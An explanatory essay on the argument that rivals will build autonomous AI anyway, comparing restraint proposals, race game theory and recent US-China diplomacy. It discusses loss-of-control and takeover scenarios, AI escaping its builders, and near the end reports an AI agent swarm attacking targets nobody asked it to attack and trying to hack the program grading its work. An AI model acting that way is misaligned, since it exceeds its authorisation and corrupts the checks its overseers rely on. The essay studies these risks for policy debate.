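# If rivals will build autonomous AI anyway: how proposals for restraint answer the objection

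## What is the objection, and which proposals try to answer it?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled people across most cognitive work. Superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all of it. Several of the world's largest companies are trying to build both. Since 2023 a growing number of researchers and advocacy groups have proposed that governments use national law and international agreements to stop or delay this work and steer developers towards more limited AI that people can control. Their main worry is loss of control, meaning that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. They also worry about war, misuse and the concentration of power.

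The most common objection to these proposals is that if one country holds back, a rival will build autonomous AI anyway and gain the power that comes with it. The argument is mostly about the United States and China, whose companies lead the field.

### Compute, agents and tools

Most modern AI systems are neural networks, which are huge sets of numbers called weights. Developers train a network by adjusting its weights little by little until it does a task well. Running the trained network to get an answer is called inference. Training and inference both use compute, which means computing work and the chips that supply it. Total compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers, and speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s).

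In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) estimated that training the leading models of the time took 10^25 to 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP). Running such a model at the pace of human thought takes only about 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s, which one to ten Nvidia H100 chips can supply. A data centre that can train a model can therefore run a great many copies of it. One that performs 10^26 FLOP in a hundred days works at roughly 10^19 FLOP/s, enough for a thousand copies or more. Systems that reason at length before answering need more computation. Aguirre roughly estimated that OpenAI's o3 model would need 10^20 FLOP/s to solve a set of abstract puzzles as fast as a competent person. This is one reason he wants limits on inference as well as on training.

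Some AI systems only supply information, and a person decides what to do with it. An AI agent acts on its own, with more or less supervision, by running programs, sending messages or placing orders. Aguirre considers three properties important: autonomy, generality (how many kinds of task a system can do) and intelligence (how well it does them). He reads AGI as "autonomous general intelligence" and thinks the danger is greatest when all three are high. Tool AI is AI that people keep under control because it lacks, or strictly limits, at least one of the three. Examples are a superhuman Go program, which is highly intelligent but narrow, and a self-driving car, which is autonomous but narrow. Aguirre thinks such tools could deliver almost everything people want from AI. He admits that the boundary is hard to maintain, because pushing one property very far tends to raise the others, and someone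 may easily turn a very capable general system into an agent.

A plan to prevent superintelligence may also have to prevent AGI because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces its successors. An AI that matches the best human AI researchers could speed up the development of a much stronger one.

Governments have some control over AI development because so few firms can make the best chips. Only ASML of the Netherlands makes the machines that etch them. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures the vast majority, and Nvidia designs most of them, with AMD and Google among the few other designers. MIRI's *Summary*, a 2026 digest of a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also lists high-bandwidth memory as a bottleneck. The concentration persists because the work is extremely hard, and other firms that have tried to enter the market have had little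 success. Aguirre compares advanced chips to enriched uranium because they are physical, scarce and expensive, unlike software, which anyone can easily copy across a border. Sixteen H100s cost about half a million dollars in 2025, and frontier training takes thousands.

### Useless or harmful?

Aguirre writes that when anyone proposes real caution, others immediately object that "if we're stopped, they are going to rush ahead". "They" means China to an American, the United States to a Chinese official, and both to a European or an Indian. The objection combines two claims, and an answer to one may not answer the other.

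The weaker claim is that restraint is useless because someone else will build the system anyway, so a country that stops changes only who builds it and perhaps when. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* describes a version of this belief about companies, that if one does not achieve AGI another will, and says this air of inevitability gives governments an excuse not to act. That is a fair complaint about how people use the argument, but it doesn't make the argument wrong, and some of the strongest advocates of a halt agree with much of the argument. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimated that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but no one else did, the next developer would probably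 catch up within a couple of years.

"Useless" is still too strong, because delay has some value if people use the time, as Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in an interview for Axios' *First look* (2026). But six months is not much, because Scher and colleagues think even a five-year pause might be too short to make superintelligence safe.

The stronger claim is that restraint does harm, because the country that builds the system will dominate those that don't. According to Aguirre, military and intelligence leaders see AGI as possibly the biggest change in warfare since nuclear weapons, and fear that the first country to have it would gain an advantage nobody could overcome. He points to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress and has recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Scher and colleagues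 list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their own plan.

The two claims call for different policies. A government that thinks restraint is merely useless has no reason to hold back but little reason to hurry, while one that thinks restraint is harmful has a reason to race. The stronger claim also assumes that whoever builds the system can control it and profit from it. If the system escapes its builder's control, both countries lose to it, and the builder gains no advantage over the country that held back.

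The argument that restraint is harmful rests on five premises:

1. Rivals want the system.
2. Rivals are able to build it.
3. If they have promised not to, nobody sees them break the promise.
4. If somebody does see it, nobody punishes or stops them.
5. The builder gains power over the countries that held back.

Without the last premise, what remains is the claim that restraint is useless.

The objector needs only one of the premises about broken promises, because an agreement fails if cheating goes undetected and also if it is detected and nobody acts. Anyone who relies on a treaty therefore has to show both that inspectors would find a secret project and that other parties would respond. By contrast, if a rival doesn't want to build autonomous AI, or can't, either fact alone defeats both forms of the objection.

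The answers target different premises of the objection. The argument that superintelligence would overpower its own builders challenges the premise that building it benefits the builder, and therefore that rivals will want to build it. Aguirre's precedent is the late Cold War, when American and Soviet leaders came to accept that nobody could win a nuclear war and agreed to reduce their arsenals. The argument restrains only governments that believe it, because a government that wrongly expects to stay in control will race as hard as one that is right. Control over chip-making would limit rivals' ability to build. Inspections address hidden breaches, while sanctions and force address open ones. Sabotage would limit the ability to build and also make it harder to build without being punished. Defences built with tool AI would reduce what the builder gains.

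Compute caps and bans on dangerous properties, which take up much of the proposals, define what counts as a breach. This is valuable because inspectors can only look for what the rules define, but the caps and bans don't refute any of the five premises by themselves.

### Four proposals

The number of such plans is growing. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews proposals made since 2023 and ends with its own treaty proposal. But few plans go into much detail. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), Barnett, Scher and Abecassis counted *A Narrow Path*, *Keep the Future Human* and *Superintelligence Strategy* among the only plans involving a halt that were specific enough to assess. MIRI, where all three authors work, released its draft treaty a few months later.

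ControlAI, a nonprofit directed by Andrea Miotti, published *A Narrow Path* in October 2024. The plan aims to prevent superintelligence for twenty years and to use the time to build institutions and a science of controllable AI. In the first phase, countries would immediately prohibit dangerous capabilities such as AI that improves AI, license developers based on how much compute they use, and require them to justify the safety of their systems. In the second, international institutions would keep those measures from collapsing under geopolitical rivalry. The third phase is to build powerful AI under human control. ControlAI has since turned the plan into a campaign. *The Direct Institutional Plan* calls for individual countries to pass the rules at home first, then build pressure for a treaty. The objection is strongest before the treaty, when a few countries have bound themselves and their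 rivals have not.

**Keep the Future Human.** In this essay, dated 5 March 2025, Aguirre, executive director of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, argues that humanity should close the "gates" to full AGI and superintelligence and build tool AI instead. He proposes public accounting of compute, hard caps on training and inference, strict legal liability for systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and licences that grow more demanding as systems grow more capable. Developers could avoid the strict liability by showing that a system is weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. He wants China and the United States each to conclude independently that superintelligence is not in their interest, and then to make an agreement that assures each that the other is not cheating. His reply to the objection rests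 mostly on the two countries reaching that conclusion, because he holds that AGI would absorb power rather than grant it. He also endorses *A Narrow Path*, but expects its more centralised scheme, with a single international body in charge of all frontier development, to need even more political will than his own.

**Superintelligence Strategy.** Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, published this paper in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. It fits only loosely among these proposals because it doesn't call for a ban. They consider a voluntary moratorium unrealistic, since militaries want the capabilities it would rule out, and they call a treaty without verification toothless. They rely instead on deterrence through Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states threaten to disable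 any rival project that seeks dominance through AI. They also want export controls and tight security to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and other rogue actors, and they urge states to compete, for instance by making advanced chips at home and adopting AI in their armed forces. Of the four proposals, this one concedes most to the objection, because it accepts that rivals want the technology and relies on the prospect of losing the project to restrain them.

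**MIRI's draft agreement.** In November 2025 Scher and colleagues published a complete draft treaty to postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades, until developers can build it safely. They reason that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction is unacceptable, and that the halt must cover every country because otherwise the less cautious would continue. The United States and China would lead the coalition and form its first Executive Council. The treaty would prohibit training above a set amount of compute, restrict research that leads towards superintelligence, and move every cluster larger than sixteen H100s, or the equivalent, into monitored facilities. US and Chinese inspectors would have to approve the larger permitted training runs. If a state or group tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and, in extreme cases, launch targeted cyber or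 military attacks. Scher and colleagues say that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to sign such a treaty, so they also propose smaller steps towards it.

In July 2026, Kokotajlo and five co-authors from the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario released Plan A, which would spread the arrival of superintelligence over many years, "maybe a decade or so", as co-author Thomas Larsen told Axios. *Introducing Plan A* explains that Plan A's scenario gives the United States unusual foresight but has all other countries behave as they naturally would, which includes trying to thwart the Americans when doing so benefits them.

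Barnett and colleagues concluded that every plan they examined, including deterrence, needs substantial control over compute, and that most depend on some techniques for which no working prototype yet existed. They judged that tracking chip shipments through manufacturers was feasible in 2025, but that location tracking built into the chips was far from ready. Apart from control over compute, the four proposals depend on quite different things.

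| | *A Narrow Path* | *Keep the Future Human* | *Superintelligence Strategy* | MIRI's draft agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute caps | Yes, through licences | Central | No | Central |
| Bans on properties | Central | Mainly liability and licensing instead | No | Bans lines of research instead |
| Verification | Yes | Yes, largely through the chips | Secondary to states' own intelligence | Central, with inspectors on site |
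| Control of chip supply | Supporting | Central | Yes, against rogue actors | Central |
| Treaty enforcement | Yes | Yes, in outline | No | Yes, from sanctions to force |
| Sabotage | No | No | Central, as a threat | Last resort |

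## Does the country that builds it first gain power?

Restraint does harm only if the country that builds autonomous AI ends up stronger than the one that holds back. People who want to race usually assume the builder will be stronger, since that has been true of most military technology. Aguirre thinks this is false of AGI. He argues that no country can safely win a race, and that the winner would probably lose control of what it built.

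### Four ways a race can end

According to Aguirre, a race that has begun can end in only four ways:

1. The racers stop, by agreement or because someone forces them to.
2. One side builds strong AGI first and then stops the others.
3. The racers destroy one another's capacity to race.
4. Several of them keep going and reach superintelligence at about the same time.

Only the second looks like a victory. But getting an obedient AGI first isn't enough, because rivals will soon have one too unless the winner stops them. Aguirre considers the possible ways to do this and finds none of them promising. He argues that using new weapons would mean war, and that cyberattacks would escalate into war. He calls it "magical thinking" to suppose that the AGI could persuade rivals to give up, and he is just as skeptical that the winner could buy them out.

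Rivals can see a breakthrough coming. If the Chinese government believed an American project was about to gain unstoppable power, it would have a strong motive to steal or destroy the system, and Washington would have the same motive if the breakthrough came in China or India. The attacks might start small, with sabotage of training runs or chip factories. Aguirre expects them to grow, because they can only really stop once everyone has lost the ability to race or the ability to attack, and some of these countries have nuclear weapons. An attempt to win therefore tends to lead to mutual destruction. Hendrycks and colleagues base their deterrence scheme on a similar expectation.

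If several countries reach superintelligence at about the same time, they will have rushed the careful work that control requires. They may then lose control, and the AI ends up with the power. If they keep control, several hostile governments each hold an extremely powerful system, which Aguirre thinks would again probably lead to war. He therefore considers stopping the only acceptable outcome.

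The list leaves out a race that nobody wins, in which the leader grows richer and better armed but never becomes able to dominate anyone. The argument that trying to win leads to war also depends on rivals noticing in time, believing what they see and being willing to fight over it, so it won't convince a government that expects to move secretly or very fast. Still, anyone who recommends winning has to explain how the winner would stop everyone else, and what harm that would do.

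### Would the builder stay in control?

Aguirre's later essay *Control Inversion* (2025) argues that a country that builds autonomous AI first would not have won, even if nobody attacks it. A tool gives power to the person who uses it. Aguirre thinks AI does this less as it becomes more intelligent, more general and above all more autonomous, and instead absorbs power from the people around it.

He says people meaningfully control a system only if they can understand it, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He gives three reasons why nobody could do all this with a superintelligence. People would be trying to control an opponent that is faster and better at strategy. Even if the system's goals exactly matched its owners', it would be so much faster and more complex than they are that their control would be meaningless. And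 competition pushes companies and armies to hand more decisions to AI, because those that wait for a human to approve each step fall behind.

Aguirre illustrates the difference in speed with a chief executive who experiences time at a fiftieth of the rate of the company. While the boss sleeps for eight hours, more than two weeks pass for the staff. In Jack Clark's retelling in *Import AI 435* (Clark, 2025), the company finds well-meaning ways to work around its boss because it can't keep waiting for decisions. Clark, who works at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, called the analogy "quite persuasive". *Keep the Future Human* has a more extreme version, in which a fern is in charge of General Motors. The bylaws could require the company to do what the fern wants, but the fern would still not be running it.

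If this is right, the most frightening part of the objection, that a rival could gain power by building autonomous AI first, no longer holds. If humanity loses control of AI, the Communist Party loses control of China and the American government loses control of the United States, no matter which country built the system.

The three reasons are not equally strong. The first assumes that the system will have goals its owners don't share. Some researchers have offered theorems to show that artificial agents tend to seek power, but *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) disputes how much these theorems establish. The argument from speed doesn't need them, since it applies to a loyal system too, but it is much weaker for AGI than for superintelligence. Aguirre concedes that AI at the level of human experts might be manageable, as human experts more or less are. He also concedes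 that a controlled superintelligence might be possible in theory if developers expanded its abilities gradually and verified its behaviour with mathematical proofs, though this would reverse almost everything about how they work now.

A government could accept most of this and still want to race, hoping to defeat its rivals with AGI while it still controlled the system, and then stop. Aguirre answers that this period would be short, because even a modestly superhuman system has several ways to improve itself. The plan's success therefore depends largely on whether AI becomes powerful enough to dominate other countries before it becomes too powerful to control. Nobody knows which would happen first, but a system able to overwhelm a nuclear-armed state would have to be very capable, so control might be lost first.

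### The case for leading

The opposing case assumes that the builder can control the system. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that if AI can do most or all work, the amount of inference a country can run matters to its economy roughly as much as its labour force does today. He adds that AI could bring military dominance through drone swarms, decisive cyberweapons or something nobody has imagined yet. Sufficiently strong AI could presumably upset nuclear deterrence. In the extreme case, a country could gain what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to dominate the world completely.

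Such an advantage might last. Dictators have always needed people to watch, arrest and shoot others, and the people given these orders sometimes refuse. AI could remove that limit on a dictator's power. On this view, a democracy that holds back while a dictatorship builds autonomous AI risks a result it may never be able to undo.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) made a Manhattan-style programme to build AGI the first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress*, which all twelve members approved. The Commission wanted the government to offer multiyear contracts to AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and to give the project national priority for supplies. Aguirre complains that the Commission offered surprisingly little justification. Its definition of AGI is also a problem, because systems that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task" are close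 to what most people call superintelligence, which Aguirre thinks nobody could control.

*2028*, a policy paper Anthropic published in May 2026, makes a more careful case. It calls the word "race" misleading because the contest for advantage continues without a finish line. Anthropic wants the United States and its allies to be 12 to 24 months ahead of China by 2028, partly for military reasons. Its own Mythos Preview model can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together without human help. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Communist Party would have had first use of it.

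Anthropic also argues that a clear lead makes AI development safer. When two countries are close, companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments become reluctant to regulate. A country with a comfortable lead has time to be careful, and Anthropic thinks it would also be better placed to influence safety in China. There is some evidence that a Chinese lead would be more dangerous. In 2025 only three of thirteen top Chinese developers published any safety evaluations. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, used a common trick for getting round safeguards and found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models.

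This is a serious argument, even though Anthropic would profit from the policies it recommends. If somebody is going to build the system, it is better that the builder has time and uses it. But a lead makes AI safer only if the leader uses it to work on safety, and a lead over China doesn't stop American companies from racing one another. Two years may also be too short, since Scher and colleagues doubt whether five would be enough. Aguirre also expects China to consider sabotage if the United States has a commanding lead.

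On the other hand, a country with a two-year lead can pause for longer before rivals catch up than one with a six-month lead. Someone who wants an international halt could therefore support much of what Anthropic proposes, provided that the leading country eventually offers to stop.

### An illustrative game

The disagreement is partly about how likely catastrophe is, and a simple game with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Two countries each decide whether to build or hold back. If both hold back, each scores 0. A country that builds and wins scores *W* = 10, and the loser scores −10. In a catastrophe, such as permanent loss of control, each country loses 90.

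Let *p* be the chance that a country building alone causes a catastrophe. Its expected score is (1 − *p*)*W* − 90*p*. This is better than the 0 it gets from mutual restraint only if

*p* < *W* / (*W* + 90),

which is 10 per cent when *W* = 10. A country that holds back while the other builds expects −10(1 − *p*) − 90*p*. If both race, assume that each is equally likely to win. The gains and losses then cancel out, leaving −90*q*, where *q* is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe.

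| What the two countries do | Country's score if the risk is 5%, alone or in a race | Country's score if the risk is 20% alone, 25% in a race |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| It builds, the other holds back | 5 | −10 |
| It holds back, the other builds | −14 | −26 |
| Both race | −4.5 | −22.5 |

At 5 per cent the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by building, whatever the other does, so both race and score −4.5 when they could have had 0. Trust doesn't help, because a country that was certain its rival would keep a promise would still gain 5 by breaking its own. Only a penalty of more than 5 changes this, and if inspectors catch only half of all cheats, the penalty has to be more than 10.

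At 20 and 25 per cent, each country prefers to hold back if the other does, because building alone would bring −10. But if the other races, each prefers to race too, because racing brings −22.5 and holding back brings −26. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Two countries that would both rather stop could still race because each expects the other to. Inspections can solve this without punishment, since a country that knows its rival isn't building has no reason to build.

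With these numbers, a country should hold back unless it thinks its rival is more than about 74 per cent likely to build. Nearer the threshold, it needs much more reassurance. If the risk is 11 per cent when it builds alone and 16 per cent in a race, it should hold back only if it thinks the rival is less than about 18 per cent likely to build.

Restraint sometimes makes sense even without an agreement. If the risk is 20 per cent when one country builds alone but more than 29 per cent when two race, a country does better to hold back even if its rival is already building, because the added danger outweighs the chance of winning.

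The 10 per cent threshold depends on the invented scores. If winning scored 30, building alone would be worthwhile up to a risk of 25 per cent. If a catastrophe scored −990, the limit would be 1 per cent. Some leaders may think defeat is as bad as catastrophe, which would make the loser's score −90. The threshold for building alone would stay at 10 per cent, because a lone builder has no rival to lose to, but these leaders would always race if they expected their rival to.

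Aguirre argues in *Control Inversion*, in effect, that *p* is close to 100 per cent for superintelligence. Anthropic hopes that a comfortable lead would lower *p*.

### Is racing in anyone's interest?

In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) try to show that racing isn't in a country's interest, even on mostly selfish grounds. They start with a prisoner's dilemma like the one advocates of racing have in mind. Each country gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race, and 0 if only the other races. They then make two changes to this game.

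The first is to cut the value of a race from 2 to 1, because racing is more dangerous than its advocates admit. Misaligned AI, meaning AI that doesn't act as its makers intend, might seize power. Catastrophe could also follow if someone misuses a perfectly obedient system, a frightened rival starts a preventive war, repeated shocks make society collapse, or people gradually hand everything over to machines. Solving alignment deals with only the first of these dangers. A race also makes alignment harder to solve, because if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next replaces it. Laws and treaties also take time to make, however good the AI is.

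The second change is to cut the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because the first country to build AGI may not get a decisive advantage unless it is far ahead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that AI at a hypothetical capability level of 30 might dominate a rival at level 15, but not one only slightly behind. Large leads are also hard to keep. On a five-level scale of cybersecurity, where the top level means keeping out the best-resourced states, people generally put AI companies at level two or three, so a rival government could steal the weights. If self-improving AI did produce a huge lead, it would also raise the risk that the leader loses control.

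They say racing is no longer the dominant strategy after these changes, but this is true only in a narrow sense. When the rival holds back, a country now gets 3 whether it races or not. When the rival races, the country gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing therefore never does worse and sometimes does better, so a government with even a slight doubt that its rival will hold back should race. The same is true in the invented game when the risk is exactly 10 per cent.

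Their own arguments can easily fill this gap. They count the added danger from misuse and gradual handover only when both countries race, though it also threatens a country that races alone. If they lowered the score for racing alone even slightly, holding back would become the better response to a rival that holds back, making this an assurance game. Counting the benefits they expect from cooperation, such as shared safety research, would have the same effect. They also acknowledge that extinction may be much worse than a rival's dominance, which would make racing a worse choice than it is under their scoring.

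Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race whatever it does. They think the case is unrealistic, because nobody is certain to race and because a country that races makes its rival more likely to do so. They also denied in 2025 that a race between countries was under way, pointing out that governments were investing little in frontier AI, that researchers still moved between countries, and that many leading models were open-weight, so anyone could download them. The evidence about open-weight models has since weakened. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that Chinese companies seemed to be moving away from open release and keeping their best models to themselves.

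They are right that a country racing to build autonomous AI first can provoke its rivals to race too. But the objection is about what to do if a rival will build it anyway. They set that question aside and propose changing the rival's mind through deterrence and agreements. That is a reason to try those first, but it gives little guidance to a government that has tried them and failed.

### When governments disagree about the risk

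One confident government can be enough to start a race, even if its rival thinks racing is very dangerous. Suppose one government puts the risk of catastrophe at 5 per cent, while the other puts it at 20 per cent if only one country builds the AI and 25 per cent if both race. The first government builds regardless of what the other does. The second would prefer that neither build, but it joins the race once it sees its rival building.

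The confident government may well be the one that is mistaken. If several governments estimate the same danger with some error, the first to go ahead will tend to be the one with the lowest estimate, which is also the estimate most likely to be too low. An agreement between a worried government and a confident one needs inspections to reassure the first and a penalty to restrain the second, because inspections alone would not restrain it.

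Restraint is harder still if each government believes that only its own side can keep control. Aguirre's Cold War precedent is weak here. On his account, American and Soviet leaders changed their minds because of nuclear winter, which would have ruined the attacker even if nobody fired back. Neither side could suppose that the smoke from its own bombs would be harmless, but a government can easily suppose that its own engineers are more careful than the enemy's. Anthropic's figures on Chinese safety testing give Americans some grounds for that belief.

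A government that believes its rival is reckless has more reason to fear being cheated, but no more reason to cheat. Suppose each government in the invented game puts the risk at 5 per cent if it builds and 30 per cent if its rival does. It then expects −34 from holding back while the rival builds, and −14.5 from racing, if each is equally likely to finish first and haste adds no further risk. Racing in response is therefore better by 19.5 points, compared with 9.5 when the government thought both sides equally safe. But building alone while the rival holds back is still worth only 5, so the penalty needed to prevent cheating hasn't grown, and an agreement that both sides keep is worth more than before.

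A government is more likely to hold back if it learns that its own AI has escaped control than if it learns that a rival's has. An escape at home makes building look worse, but if the rival won't stop, news of an escape there makes holding back look more dangerous.

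## Would China and the United States really refuse to hold back?

Two governments that both fear losing control of AI may still race if each is sure the other will, and many Americans are sure that China will. In *How China Thinks About AI*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) describes an argument he often hears: America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but it can't slow down unless China does, and China won't, so America can't. Thompson adds that very intelligent people in the industry keep telling him they are not experts on China, then defend American strategy with claims about China.

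"China won't slow down" can mean that China won't stop alone, or that it won't stop even if the United States stops too. Probably neither country would stop alone, but a treaty wouldn't require either to. If China wouldn't stop even alongside the United States, a treaty would be impossible. Nobody has tested this, because neither government has publicly offered the other a mutual halt.

The statements and actions cited as evidence also differ in how binding they are. Statements are easy to make. A company that pauses gives up time and money, but it can start again whenever it likes. Only a law or an agreement with penalties would make it hard to back out.

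### Chinese officials on losing control

In mid-November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on global AI governance that warned of an "intelligence explosion", the runaway growth in ability that recursive self-improvement might cause. A follow-up on the journal's website, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) ("What practical challenges does global AI governance face?"), repeats the warning. It says frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival. It adds that no country can manage such risks alone.

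This is close to what Aguirre hopes the Chinese government will come to believe. According to *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called the essay's language on existential risk the strongest in such an authoritative outlet. But jacquesthibs also cautions that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, that the Chinese phrase can also mean a looser "burst" of intelligence, and that the essay doesn't call for anyone to slow down.

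The warning about survival takes up only one sentence of the follow-up, after passages on deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Qiushi then complains, citing the World Bank, that a few rich countries have 87 per cent of large AI models and 91 per cent of the industry's venture capital. Anyone worried about that wants developing countries to have more AI, which is hard to combine with a halt unless the halt leaves plenty of useful tools for everyone.

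Two months earlier, in September, another senior official had ranked the dangers differently. Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security, listed six major AI risks in an official journal. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, reported that Chen put the threat to China's political system and ideology first. He also named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. Thorbecke (2026), in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China*, noted that Chen never mentioned human extinction, and that Beijing had just dismissed American warnings about it as "fearmongering".

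It is hard to know whether the Party's view changed between September and November, or whether a spy chief and a theory journal just emphasize different dangers. The difference matters because China has a reason to race if it fears American AI, but a reason to stop if it fears its own.

China shows some signs of preparing for the second danger. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the risks that Anthropic's researchers describe. On 3 November, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, the Chinese news site ifeng reported that month. These are still plans, and even once the standards exist, they may regulate how companies build powerful AI without limiting how powerful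 it gets.

### Chinese laboratories on building it

Chinese companies talk openly about recursive self-improvement. According to jacquesthibs, the developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". His impression is that people at these companies now believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. If so, they may also think AI is easier to control than Aguirre does, since somebody who expects AI to level off at about the ability of a human expert has little reason to fear recursive self-improvement.

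Liu Shengyu, an engineer at the Chinese company DeepSeek, gave a gloomier reason for carrying on. He writes kernels, the low-level code that makes chips run AI models efficiently, and expects AI to do this as well as he can within a year. In a blog post translated in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026), he reasoned that if he slacked off or sabotaged a model's training, other companies would build theirs anyway and end his career just the same. He concluded, "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too." He also said he especially didn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI.

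This is the same objection Americans make, applied to different rivals. Liu is only one employee, and he was worried more about jobs than about extinction. But his post shows that people can join a race they dislike, so the fact that Chinese and American laboratories are racing is weak evidence that they would refuse to stop if everyone else did.

### Trump on winning

Chinese officials have about as much reason, from the public record, to think that the United States won't slow down. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that President Trump has described beating China as what counts most in AI. Trump has also shown some unease, saying of superintelligence that "it may be too super". But when he met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026, he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI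 to remain under human control. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted the two approaches.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who handled much of the AI diplomacy, wants both competition and cooperation. After Shenzhen he said that American laboratories must keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to the Reuters report *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026). He didn't think this conflicted with an agreement on military AI.

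Xi may sound more cautious than Trump partly because China is behind, and a country that is behind gives up less by calling for rules. His words would be better evidence that China is willing to hold back if it were ahead, or if Chinese companies had visibly slowed down.

### What the two summits settled

Trump and Xi met for three days in Washington in late September 2026 and again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. The Washington meeting produced "no major breakthroughs", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military* (2026), but the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. Some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone".

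The White House also said that the two sides had agreed to refer to AI as "super intelligence". The new "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is about the risks and benefits of AI in general, and its name doesn't mean that the two countries are negotiating over superintelligence in the usual sense.

The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Trump said that he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails" for AI. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. The official Chinese account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump") (Yang and Wang, 2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, mentions neither agreement. According to Xinhua, Xi said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control at all times, and Trump wanted more cooperation on farm products,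 energy and superintelligence.

| Outcome | Who announced it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Channel for AI incidents (September) | Both governments | Which incidents count, and what each side would tell the other |
| Dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI (September) | The White House, with the next meeting due by November | Whether it will ever discuss limits on development |
| Human involvement in military decisions (November) | Bessent, but not Xinhua | How it would work, and which actions are "major" |
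| "Joint guardrails" (November) | Trump, but not Xinhua | What they are |

Neither government announced a limit on training, research or compute, or a way to check on the other. Ordoñez (2026) reported in *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* that Trump's press conference after the trip offered few actual results.

The military pledge is the most specific of the November outcomes, but it is still vague. Bessent first described it as covering "any military decisions", then said, much more narrowly, that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that neither side had explained how the pledge would work. The pledge also restricts only how armies use AI, so a country could keep it and still build superintelligence. If Aguirre is right about speed, a human who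 approves decisions prepared by a much faster system wouldn't really be in control.

The incident channel could be more useful. If an American system escaped control and attacked networks abroad, China might mistake this for a deliberate attack, and a phone call could prevent a war. News of such an accident could also persuade the other side that the danger is real. But the country that had the accident would have to admit it, and nobody has said what it must report.

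Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. In Shenzhen they agreed to draw up an action plan for a stable relationship, so they will at least have more chances to propose something stronger.

### Amodei's plan to slow down

Some pressure for restraint has come from inside the industry. In July 2026, AI workers petitioned for international coordination. People who sign such a petition tell their employers and governments that they would accept limits that also applied to their competitors.

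In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, a leading laboratory, joined in. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly, and he gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack, and had tried to hack the program that graded their work. That incident, which involved the AI company Hugging Face, did little damage, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar, more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

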